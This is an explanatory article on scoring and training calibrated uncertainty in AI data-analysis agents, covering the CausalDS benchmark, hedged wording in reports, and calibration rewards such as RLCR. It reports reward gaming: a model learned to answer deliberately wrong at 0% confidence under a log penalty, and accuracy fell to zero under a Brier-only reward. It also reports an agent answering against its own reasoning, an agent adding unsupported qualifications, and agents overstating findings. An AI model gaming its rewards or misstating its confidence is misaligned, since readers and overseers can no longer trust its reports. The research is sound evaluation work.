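Lower scores are better, and the narrow interval scores better than the wider one if the program added 0.3, which is 88% likely. But if the program added nothing, the narrow interval scores so much worse that its average across both cases is 1.16, compared with 0.57 for the wider interval.

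Over many datasets, the honest interval has an average score of 0.66. Intervals half as wide average 1.26 and cover the truth 67% of the time. Intervals twice as wide as the honest one average 1.11 and almost always cover it. *Reliable Risk Estimation* has a more extreme example, a bound guaranteed to cover the truth but so wide that it scores above 10. The best valid method scores 0.28.

The score also rewards an agent for using what it knows about the program. Suppose the maker draws the planted differences from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.14, as in the earlier shrinkage example. If the observed difference is 0.28, the 95% interval that accounts for this distribution is −0.06 to 0.34. Such intervals score 0.47 on average, which is better than the 0.66 for textbook intervals. Both kinds have 95% coverage, so coverage could not distinguish them.

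A poor interval score can come from a bad point estimate or a bad interval width. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) uses the interval score as its main criterion but also reports the error of the point estimate to tell the two apart.

### Effects with more than one possible value

As in the example of the two clinics, even unlimited data may not determine the size of an effect. One story in CausalDS, the causal reasoning benchmark by Leban and colleagues, is about farmers deciding whether to irrigate. Farmers are more likely to irrigate if their subsoil is permeable, and permeable subsoil also reduces erosion. The dataset records irrigation and erosion but not the subsoil, which is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both.

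Suppose irrigated fields lose 2 tons more soil per hectare than the others. Irrigation may add 2 tons of loss on average while the subsoil makes no difference, or it may add 3 tons while permeable subsoil under the irrigated fields reduces the loss by 1 ton. A larger sample would not show which explanation is correct.

An effect is identifiable if the distribution of the recorded variables, together with the known causal structure, leaves only one possible value for it. The effect of irrigation here is not identifiable. It would be if the file recorded the subsoil and both kinds of field were sometimes irrigated, because the agent could then compare irrigated and unirrigated fields with the same subsoil.

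An agent can sometimes estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder. Suppose irrigation causes erosion only by loosening the topsoil, the file records how loose the topsoil is, and the subsoil, which is the hidden confounder, doesn't affect looseness directly. The agent can then use the front-door method, which combines the estimated effect of irrigation on looseness with that of looseness on erosion. An agent therefore has to work out the causal structure before deciding whether to estimate or abstain.

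### The two CausalDS exams

CausalDS first appeared in July 2026, and Leban and colleagues have since revised it. For each task, a program draws a causal graph showing which variables affect others. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them, and an automatic check compares the story with the graph. Equations attached to the graph generate the data and determine the true answer.

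In many tasks, the program also replaces some variables with noisy measurements and gives their true values for only 4–15% of the rows. This makes an effect harder to estimate but never changes whether it is identifiable.

Grading abstention is fair only if the stories make the causal structure clear. They seem to, since agents asked to draw the graph from the story alone got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts.

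The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published studies and other benchmarks. The hard exam has 200, mostly about effects, with much noisier measurements. Abstaining is the correct answer on 16 of the realistic tasks and 56 of the hard ones. Leban and colleagues had to choose the share of unidentifiable effects themselves, because 99.6% of the problems in their real-world sources were identifiable. Researchers rarely publish problems they could not solve, so this figure is weak evidence about the questions that users bring to agents.

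Five closed and seven open-weight models took each exam three times in a sandbox with code execution but no internet access.

### Intervals that are too narrow

For all twelve agents, the 95% intervals for average effects contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both exams. The realistic exam has only seven such intervals per run, so its results for any one agent are imprecise. In a set of 2,231 intervals that also includes other kinds of causal effect, coverage was 56% on the realistic exam and 37% on the hard one. Measurement noise lowered coverage from 79% when the agents saw the variables directly to 29% when the measurements were noisiest.

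Language models also state intervals that are too narrow when they have no dataset to analyse. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked small commercial models for intervals at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8% and found that every model's intervals contained the true value less often than the stated level.

Leban and colleagues report that 72.5% of the 1,358 misses in CausalDS were intervals centred on the truth but too narrow. The typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. In nearly all the other misses, the estimate itself was far off.

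However, their definition of "centred" is generous. It allows an error of up to 0.25 times one plus the size of the true effect, so when the effect is small, the error can be larger than the effect itself. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. This estimate counts as centred even though it is only a seventh of the true effect. Its interval score is 2.98, worse than the score of 1 that an interval from −0.5 to 0.5 would have received. The eight leading models all missed this effect in all three runs. The 72.5% therefore shows only that most errors were small in absolute terms.

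In 95% of the leading models' failed estimates, the agent computed its interval with a standard formula or by resampling the rows. Successful agents did much the same, so unusual statistical methods do not seem to be the cause of the failures. These standard methods measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of rows, but they can easily leave out the uncertainty about how to reconstruct a badly measured variable and which statistical model to fit.

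That second part can be large. In one dataset, nearly all the fields of one type had received the treatment and nearly all of another type had not. The treated and untreated groups therefore barely overlapped, and the answer depended on how the agent extrapolated. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated effects of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs, when the true effect was 0.42. An agent could represent its uncertainty more accurately by trying several defensible models and widening the interval to reflect how much their estimates differ.

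The agents also differed in how much wider their intervals needed to be. GLM 5.3, an open model, had the best coverage, and its centred misses typically needed to be 1.8 times as wide, compared with 6 to 8 times for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B.

### Estimating what cannot be estimated

The next table compares how well agents answered categorical questions, such as the sign of an effect, with how well they decided when to abstain. The abstention columns cover every task where the effect was unidentifiable or the agent abstained, and give the share of those tasks on which the agent correctly abstained.

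| Agent | Realistic: answers right | Realistic: abstention right | Hard: answers right | Hard: abstention right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 85% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 98% | 48% | 86% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 59% | 88% | 48% |
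| Kimi K3 | 96% | 34% | 86% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 90% | 41% | 77% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 29% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 87% | 84% |

On the realistic exam, eight agents answered at least 96% of the answerable questions correctly, but seven of them made the right abstention decision only 34–60% of the time. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best at abstaining on the hard exam. One task changes an abstention score on the realistic exam by about six percentage points, so the ranking of the middle agents is unreliable.

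Of 796 cases in which an agent treated an unidentifiable effect as identifiable, 502 came from tasks built around an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. In the irrigation story, the instrument is a subsidy that affects erosion only by encouraging farmers to irrigate. If we also assume that the subsidy never discourages anyone from irrigating, comparing farmers with high and low subsidies gives the average effect among farmers who irrigate because of the subsidy. The task asked for the average effect across all farmers, which this comparison does not identify.

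Kimi K2.6 explained this distinction correctly in its reasoning, then gave the wrong answer because it guessed that the question came from a course where that answer was expected. Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and additive. This assumption would make the average effect identifiable, but it was not stated in the story. Many economists make a similar assumption. A task maker who wants to penalise it should state in the prompt which assumptions the agent may add.

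Some agents abstained when they could have answered, especially on front-door problems, where they assumed the hidden confounder made the effect impossible to identify. The average pass rate on the hard exam's front-door tasks was only 41%. This figure overstates the problem, because the pass rate excludes effects that the agent estimated numerically but counts wrong abstentions as failures.

The story that accompanies a dataset can also influence whether an agent abstains. Leban and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 one front-door dataset with four different stories, keeping the numbers and causal structure the same. Both agents wrongly abstained on the same two stories.

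### Capping the penalty

Leban and colleagues divide each interval score by one plus the size of the true effect and cap the result at 10 before averaging. They chose the cap because one very poor interval could otherwise dominate an agent's average. A median would also prevent this, but it would discard the large penalties that discourage overconfidence.

The concern is justified. Without the cap, Astra's intervals on the hard exam averaged 42, compared with 1.6 for GLM. If Leban and colleagues had kept only the best of Astra's three attempts at each task, its average would have been 1.5, so a few terrible intervals account for most of the 42. Without the cap, those intervals would have dropped Astra from fourth place to last.

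But a cap weakens the incentive to be honest, because beyond a certain point a larger miss costs nothing extra. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an effect is 2 and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 0. An honest 95% interval has to include both values. Under the capped score, the agent does better to answer "exactly 2":

| Stated interval | Average score without the cap | Average score with the cap |
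|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Exactly 2 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the size of the true effect also distorts the incentive slightly, because errors count for more when the true effect is small. An agent that is 99% sure the effect is 2 and gives 0 a 1% chance should leave 0 out of its interval, but it would score better by including 0, even without the cap. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance would avoid this.

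Changing the cap to 5 or 20 moved no agent more than two places in the ranking. The ranking of existing agents therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of cap, but we cannot infer from this how an agent would behave if its developer trained it on the capped score.

Instead of capping the score, a task maker can limit the penalty for one miss by announcing the range of possible effects and trimming every stated interval to it. If all planted effects lie between −1 and 1, no 95% interval can score worse than 80, and agents still get their best expected score by reporting the interval they believe.

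The overall CausalDS score has a larger loophole. It adds the capped interval scores to the number of failed categorical tasks and some smaller terms, then divides by the number of tasks. A wrong abstention adds 1 point to that total, as one failure, while a bad interval can add 10. Astra's capped interval scores on the hard exam averaged about 2.3. If Astra had wrongly abstained on all 59 identifiable interval tasks, its overall score would have improved from 0.73 to about 0.36, moving it from fourth place to first. The threshold penalty prevents this for verdicts by fixing the value of an abstention relative to right and wrong answers. Intervals need a similar rule. One option is to give each abstention the score that the agent would get on average with an interval based only on the announced range of effects.

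### Defensible bounds

When an effect is not identifiable, the data may still rule out some values. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the farmers in the irrigation example receive a subsidy, and the outcome is whether a field erodes badly.

- With the subsidy, 90% of farmers irrigate, and 60% of their fields erode badly. That is 54% of all fields in this group. We don't know what irrigation would have done to the other 10%, so if every farmer irrigated, between 54% and 64% of fields would erode badly.
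- Without it, 90% do not irrigate, and 40% of their fields erode badly, which is 36% of all fields in this group. If nobody irrigated, between 36% and 46% would erode badly.

Irrigation therefore raises the share of badly eroded fields by at least 54 − 46 = 8 percentage points and at most 64 − 36 = 28. An agent that reports this range gives a correct and useful answer, because the range shows that irrigation worsens erosion. CausalDS would give the agent no credit, because it accepts only abstention when an effect is unidentifiable. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning on the irrigation task that an instrument can give such bounds, then correctly answered that the effect was not identifiable.

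Leban and colleagues grade these tasks pass or fail instead of using the usual interval score, which they consider "meaningless on a non-identifiable estimand". This simple rule stops an agent from passing off an unsupported estimate as a wide interval. It also has little downside when the outcome has no upper or lower limit, because the data alone then usually give no finite bounds. About 59% of the tasks on each exam have a continuous outcome.

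An interval can still be checked when the data cannot identify the effect, because the program contains a true effect and the maker can see whether an agent's bounds include it. But the data cannot determine how likely each value within the bounds is, so there is no single correct 95% interval unless the maker announces how the program chooses effects. The maker could accept bounds as a separate kind of answer and compare them with the tightest ones that the recorded variables allow. An agent that answers "between −100 and 100 percentage points" would then score nothing, and one that answers "between 8 and 28" would score more than one that abstains.

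## Hedged claims in written reports

Probabilities and intervals are easy to score, but many readers will see only the written claim in the summary. The maker of a planted-effect task has to score the wording of that claim too in order to know what those readers will believe.

### What a hedge changes

A claim commits its author to an event, such as "the program added something to group B", and to some degree of confidence in it. A hedge changes one of the two. A hedge of strength, such as "suggests", lowers the confidence without changing the event. A hedge of size ("at most 0.1") or scope ("in this sample") changes the event being claimed. Vague wording commits the author to nothing, because no dataset could show it to be wrong. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly divides claims into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated".

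Suppose group B received a treatment and the observed difference is 0.28, so the ideal analyst's probability of an effect is 88%. An agent could write any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Hedge | What would make it wrong | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The treatment works." | None | The program added nothing | 88% |
| "The data suggest that the treatment works." | Strength | The program added nothing | 88% |
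| "Any benefit is at most 0.1." | Size | The program added 0.3 | 12% |
| "In this sample, treated people scored higher." | Scope | A lower average in group B | 100% |
| "There may be some relationship." | Vague | Nothing | – |

The first two sentences describe the same event, but a reader will be more certain of it after the first. The third sounds modest but is very probably false, so hedging about size does not always make a claim more likely to be true. The fourth is certain to be true because it only describes the file, but for the same reason it gives no information about whether the treatment works.

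Leaving out a hedge about effect size can make two compatible results look contradictory. In the vitamin D experiment by Fa and Culjak, one agent estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D. The other agent reported a result "consistent with no meaningful relationship", but its 95% interval, converted to the same units, ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. If the second agent had written "any reduction is probably at most 0.05 points", readers would have seen that its analysis could not rule out the first agent's finding.

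The task's maker can check hedges of size and scope against the planted value, as with any other claim. To score a hedge of strength, the maker must work out what probability the words convey.

### A fixed vocabulary

One solution is to give the agent a list of permitted terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. American intelligence analysts must use such a list under *ICD 203*, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) gives the ranges, which include "roughly even chance" for 45–55%, "likely" for 55–80%, "very likely" for 80–95% and "almost certain" for 95–99%. Climate reports use a similar scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

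To score a term, the maker can replace it with the midpoint of its range and compute the Brier score. This loses little precision. In the running example, an ideal analyst restricted to the seven intelligence terms would average a Brier score of about 0.105, compared with 0.103 for exact probabilities.

The greater risk is that the agent picks the wrong term. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to choose a term from the climate scale for simulated predictions of events such as floods. GPT-5.4's choices differed from the experts' ranges by an average of 8 percentage points, measured from the middle of each range. Most of the other models, which were much smaller, were off by 24–41 points.

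The models also had to rate how uncertain each prediction was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 out of 1, and all the models kept to moderate terms such as "somewhat certain". This part of the test seems unfair, though, because the prompt didn't specify how small the standard deviation of a "highly certain" prediction should be. For predictions near 50%, the standard deviation ranged from about 2 to 7 percentage points. Human analysts have the same difficulty because *ICD 203* calls for a level of confidence but doesn't define the levels. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies therefore apply them inconsistently.

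Readers may also ignore the official ranges. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the numbers that 19 models gave for 11 common expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. The two mostly agreed, but the models put "possible" at about 51% and people put it at about 37%. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%, so on those averages "an effect is likely" conveys a probability 15 points lower than "it is unlikely that there is no effect".

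Another option is to learn what each agent means by a hedge such as "suggests" by recording how often its claims are true when it uses the word. This works only if the agent uses the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the share of its other answers that did not contradict it, then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase. These averages differed from the model's confidence by 0.08–0.16 on new questions from the same set and by 0.12–0.29 on questions from other sets.

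The models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A maker should therefore learn an agent's vocabulary on datasets similar to the test, and may find only two reliable levels, hedged and unhedged.

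### Asking a reader

The maker can also give the text to a person or model that has not seen the data and ask what probability the text conveys. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with a Llama 4 model, asking for the probability from the speaker's perspective. This method handles free prose, including sentences with several hedges, and the maker can score the resulting probability against the planted value.

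Readers will disagree. If $r$ is a reader's number, $\bar r$ the average over readers and $a$ the outcome, the average Brier score is

$$\text{average of } (r-a)^2 = (\bar r-a)^2 + \text{variance of } r$$

Disagreement among readers therefore adds exactly the variance of their readings to the agent's score. Petridis and colleagues note that some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others about 50%. If a third of readers take it as 10% and the rest as 50%, the disagreement adds about 0.036 to the score, three times the expected penalty for stating 99% when the right answer is 88%. Penalizing disagreement is reasonable because the text is meant for readers, and an agent can avoid the penalty by putting a number in the sentence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps the information about disagreement by treating the confidence a phrase conveys as a distribution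 instead of a single number.

A reader's own beliefs can also distort the result. Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and co-authors that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they believe the statement it accompanies, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. The maker can reduce it by replacing "vitamin D" and "depression" with neutral names before showing the text to the reader. Petridis and colleagues also cite a finding that longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

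### Comparing the claim with the evidence

A grader using a rubric judges whether a claim is stronger than its evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a grader for machine-learning papers. The grader finds the passages, tables and figures that bear on a claim in the abstract or introduction, then scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Eight models labelled the more than 10,000 claims used to train it. Two researchers checked 30 of these claims, and their agreement with the labels was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

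A rubric can be used on real papers, where nobody knows the truth, and it can catch a claim that fails to limit its scope, which a probability would not reveal. But its verdict on each claim needs to be checked against a human one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that most evidence about the reliability of agents' reports comes from experts or a single model judge, and that any validation covers, at best, whole papers rather than individual claims. For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students checked a sample of a model judge's labels. They agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had labelled supported and on none of the 12 it had labelled overstated.

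Graders can also reward a cautious style for its own sake. Liao and colleagues had a model delete only the unsupported qualifications from AI-revised paragraphs. Two AI reviewers then scored the paragraphs lower, by an average of 0.8 points out of 10 overall and 1.1 for soundness. Some of that drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts, since longer deletions lowered the scores more.

In a planted-effect task, the maker can often score a hedged claim without a rubric by subtracting the ideal analyst's probability from the probability a reader takes the claim to express. If a reader takes a sentence to mean 97% and the ideal analyst's probability is 88%, the sentence overstates the evidence by nine percentage points.

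### Hedges that carry no information

A hedge is useful if it helps readers tell weaker claims from stronger ones. Suppose an agent reports an effect whenever the observed difference exceeds 0.15, and is right 86% of the time. If it writes "suggests" in every report, readers cannot tell which claims to doubt. If it writes "suggests" for differences below 0.28 and "shows" for larger ones, 71% of its "suggests" claims are true, compared with 96% of its "shows" claims. A reader who used these rates as probabilities would get a Brier score of 0.109, compared with 0.124 if every claim had the same wording.

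The maker can test whether hedges are informative by comparing how often hedged and unhedged claims are false. If the rates are the same, the hedges don't help readers judge which claims to trust. Hedging every claim equally can still be better than stating every claim with certainty, because it may convey the right average confidence. The Brier score already rewards that, so the scoring doesn't need a bonus for cautious wording, which an agent could earn by adding "may" to everything.

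Such a bonus might encourage the kind of added qualifications that Liao and colleagues found when they asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. The paragraphs were written before ChatGPT. In those that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that the original paragraph did not support, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.04 for the human authors. Two annotators checked 60 added qualifications from three models against the full papers and agreed that 36 were redundant and 16 were warranted. In a small test, four readers found Astra's more defensive versions harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain, though they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions.

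Some of Astra's caution was justified. Both annotators agreed that it had retracted the author's claim in 18 cases, and they judged 13 of these retractions warranted and one unnecessary. A score that penalised every retraction would discourage the warranted ones.

Which way wording drifts seems to depend on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models, one of them the older GPT-4o mini, to make cautious synthetic paragraphs "more polished and compelling" for a top journal, and found that the revision drifted from the evidence in all 45 cases. Its program counted lost hedges, new promotional terms and unsupported numbers, so even small changes could count as drift. A maker could give an agent the same finished analysis once with each request and measure how far the conveyed probability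 moves.

Agents also overstate their findings when they write up their own research. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes AI-written papers that reported findings their figures did not show. In a physics simulation, *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found that three of five agents defended physically incorrect explanations, and warns that agents extend findings to conditions they never tested. But in two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) observed agents dropping their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results.

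### Uncertainty without a number

One objection to scoring hedges as probabilities is that an agent can't always put a defensible number on a doubt. In the two-clinic example, an agent may have no basis for saying how likely the clinics are to explain the difference. Forcing it to write "60%" would make its doubt look more precise than it is.

A report should not have to give a probability for every doubt, but a doubt stated only in words can still be informative. A reader of "The difference could come from the clinics" knows what to check next. The statement can also be wrong, for example if the file shows that both clinics assigned the treatment at random. *ICD 203* asks analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change it. The maker of a planted-effect task knows which problems the program created, and can therefore give credit for naming a real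 one and none for a generic list of limitations.

The objection has less force when the prompt states how the program generates the data, because a correct probability then exists.

### When the number and the summary disagree

At an observed difference of 0.177, the ideal analyst's probability is 60%. An agent could put 60% in its answer field but write "The treatment improves outcomes" in its summary. A program that checks only the answer field would rate the agent as perfectly calibrated, even though someone reading only the summary might be 97% sure of that claim.

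To measure the mismatch, the maker can hide the answer field from a reader and ask what probability the summary conveys for the same event. The event has to match because "treated people scored higher in this sample" is certain to be true here and does not contradict the 60%. The reader should also see the title and any accompanying chart, because *The Calibration Turn* points out that these can imply a stronger claim than the literal sentence. People who read only the first page will miss a caveat that appears later in the report.

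Let $q$ be the probability in the answer field, $r$ the reader's number and $p$ the correct probability. The squared gap $(r-q)^2$ is 0.137 in this example. The maker can compute it without knowing the truth, so it also works on real data. But an agent could reduce it to zero by stating 97% in both places. The maker should therefore give both numbers a Brier score against the planted value. The expected total is

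$$2p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 + (r-p)^2$$

This is lowest when the answer field and the summary both convey $p$. In the example, the answer field has an expected score of 0.24 and the summary 0.377. Adding a penalty for the gap would not change the best policy, but reporting the gap separately shows whether the problem lies in the analysis or the writing. The average of $r-q$ over many reports shows whether the summaries tend to convey more or less confidence than the numbers.

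Such a gap could easily arise when a user asks for support, since Claude Code's verdicts changed when it was given that instruction while its estimates stayed almost the same. It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary data-analysis reports.

### Keeping claims tied to evidence

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, tried to prevent overstatement during the analysis, whereas scoring finds it after the agent has written its report. Their system, StatefulDiscovery, makes the agent keep records of the patterns it has noticed, the competing explanations and the evidence for each. For every pattern it investigates, the agent lists a main hypothesis, alternatives and checks for errors in the data, then runs code to distinguish between them. It marks each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive before deciding what to claim and what to investigate next.

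In one example, readers with dyslexia seemed to lose more accuracy than others when they read faster. The relationship was significant and the choice of page did not explain it, but resampling the data gave an inconclusive result. The agent therefore kept its claim cautious and recorded the reason.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 40 real datasets with the original research questions removed. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, and could run code up to 40 times. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and on how much it added to a basic first analysis. A claim counted as high-quality if it scored at least 4 on both.

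| System | Claims | High-quality claims | Average support | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 64 (24.5%) | 3.76 | 3.09 |
| SAGA | 250 | 52 (20.8%) | 3.80 | 2.66 |
| Plain agent | 381 | 47 (12.3%) | 4.22 | 2.47 |
| OpenEvolve | 351 | 16 (4.6%) | 4.78 | 1.44 |

SAGA, the closest competitor, generates its own criteria for good findings as it works. The difference between 24.5% and 20.8% could easily be due to chance with this number of claims. The judge favoured StatefulDiscovery more clearly when comparing whole reports, with 31 wins, 7 ties and 2 losses against SAGA.

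StatefulDiscovery's claims were more ambitious than the plain agent's, but the evidence supported them less well on average. OpenEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites its analysis program, had the best support score, partly because it made easy claims. About a fifth of its claims only described the availability or format of the data. Scoring claims on support alone therefore rewards trivial ones.

The written records seem to help. When Chen and colleagues kept the same steps but stopped the agent from saving its records between rounds, average support fell from 3.76 to 3.11 and the share of high-quality claims fell from 24.5% to 13.0%. The judge's support ratings were within one point of the average human rating for 86% of the claims checked, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale.

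The test has no planted truth. The judge saw only the evidence attached to each claim, not the other analyses the agent had tried, so an agent that searched pure noise and reported the one significant result it found could receive full marks for support. Running StatefulDiscovery and the plain agent on shuffled copies of the 40 datasets would show whether the records reduce false findings or only make the reports look better supported.

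## Training agents on calibrated rewards

A developer can use a scoring rule to train an agent as well as to evaluate it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward includes a proper score for stated confidence, training should teach the model to state its confidence accurately. The experiments that support this mostly used factual questions and mathematics problems, not data analysis.

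### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches no doubt

The standard reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Like plain accuracy, it favours guessing over abstaining and gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this reward. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and, for two-thirds of them, removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so low confidence was often warranted. On a test set with all the paragraphs present, training raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. When asked for its confidence, the trained model almost always gave 90–100%. Its Brier score was 0.37, the same as if it had given 100% every time.

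### RLCR

Damani and colleagues then added a penalty for inaccurate confidence, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best to state a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is right, because the squared error is a proper score. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right.

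This second property depends on the penalty being bounded. A model can always avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns exactly 0. With the squared error, that is never better than an honest attempt. With a log penalty it often is:

| Best available answer | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, log penalty |
|---|---|---|
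| 88% likely to be right | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberately wrong, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the log penalty, a model whose best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right can expect a higher reward for deliberately giving a wrong answer. Making correct answers worth more points limits this problem to harder questions but doesn't remove it. Clipping the stated confidence removes it if correct answers are worth enough, which means at least 4.6 points when the limits are 1% and 99%.

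Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game to test whether a model would learn to exploit this loophole. The model received up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. With the log penalty, the model learned to answer −1 at 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. With the squared error, it predicted 34% of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02.

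The prompt in this game told the model that it could answer −1 with 0% confidence, so the model did not have to discover this strategy itself. On HotpotQA, where the prompt did not suggest it, training with the log penalty produced no sabotage and gave slightly worse results than training with the squared error. But bounded penalties are not safe by themselves. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only a low Brier score, not correctness, accuracy on HotpotQA also fell to zero.

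### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table shows the main HotpotQA results and averages over six question sets the models were not trained on. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
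| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than prompting the model to reason about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis.

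The improvement in Brier score is less impressive. RLCR scored 0.21 on HotpotQA, while stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.24. The model therefore learned more about its average accuracy than about which answers to doubt. Similarly, the trained model scored 0.22 in the guessing game, where always stating 34% would have scored about 0.23.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was 73% with both. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's calibration error was still 0.25.

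One variant was trained on 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty before reinforcement learning. On questions outside mathematics, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 44%, and adding one line to the prompt brought it back to 50%. An evaluator who saw only the low accuracy could have mistaken this formatting problem for lost knowledge.

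### Training on every threshold

Wu and colleagues first tried the threshold penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a random confidence threshold in each prompt, a matching penalty for wrong answers and no penalty for abstaining. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Moon had found that small models do not adjust to a stated threshold, and here training on thousands of different thresholds did not fix this.

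They then asked the model to state its confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds. Because of the link between thresholds and the Brier score, this gives $2qc - q^2$, which equals the RLCR reward. They tested the result on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 for a right-or-wrong reward. AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79, and accuracy was 40%, compared with 36%.

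The trained model separated its right and wrong answers better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had an AUROC of 0.71. GPT-5 had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.16, and solved 68% of the problems. A small model can therefore learn to recognise its wrong answers without learning to solve more problems.

This ability transferred only partly. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well behind Grok 4's 0.31, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. The trained model was right only 6% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.34. Stating 6% confidence in every answer would have scored below 0.06. The model had become much less overconfident, but its stated confidence would still have badly misled anyone who relied on it.

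Some reinforcement learning methods also train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Its prediction at the end of an answer can serve as a confidence score. The critic had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67, worse than that of the stated confidence.

### Fine-tuning the confidence alone

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, doesn't use reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. The program then reads the probability $\pi_i$ that the model gives to each possible statement from 0% to 100%, and training reduces the average Brier score of those statements:

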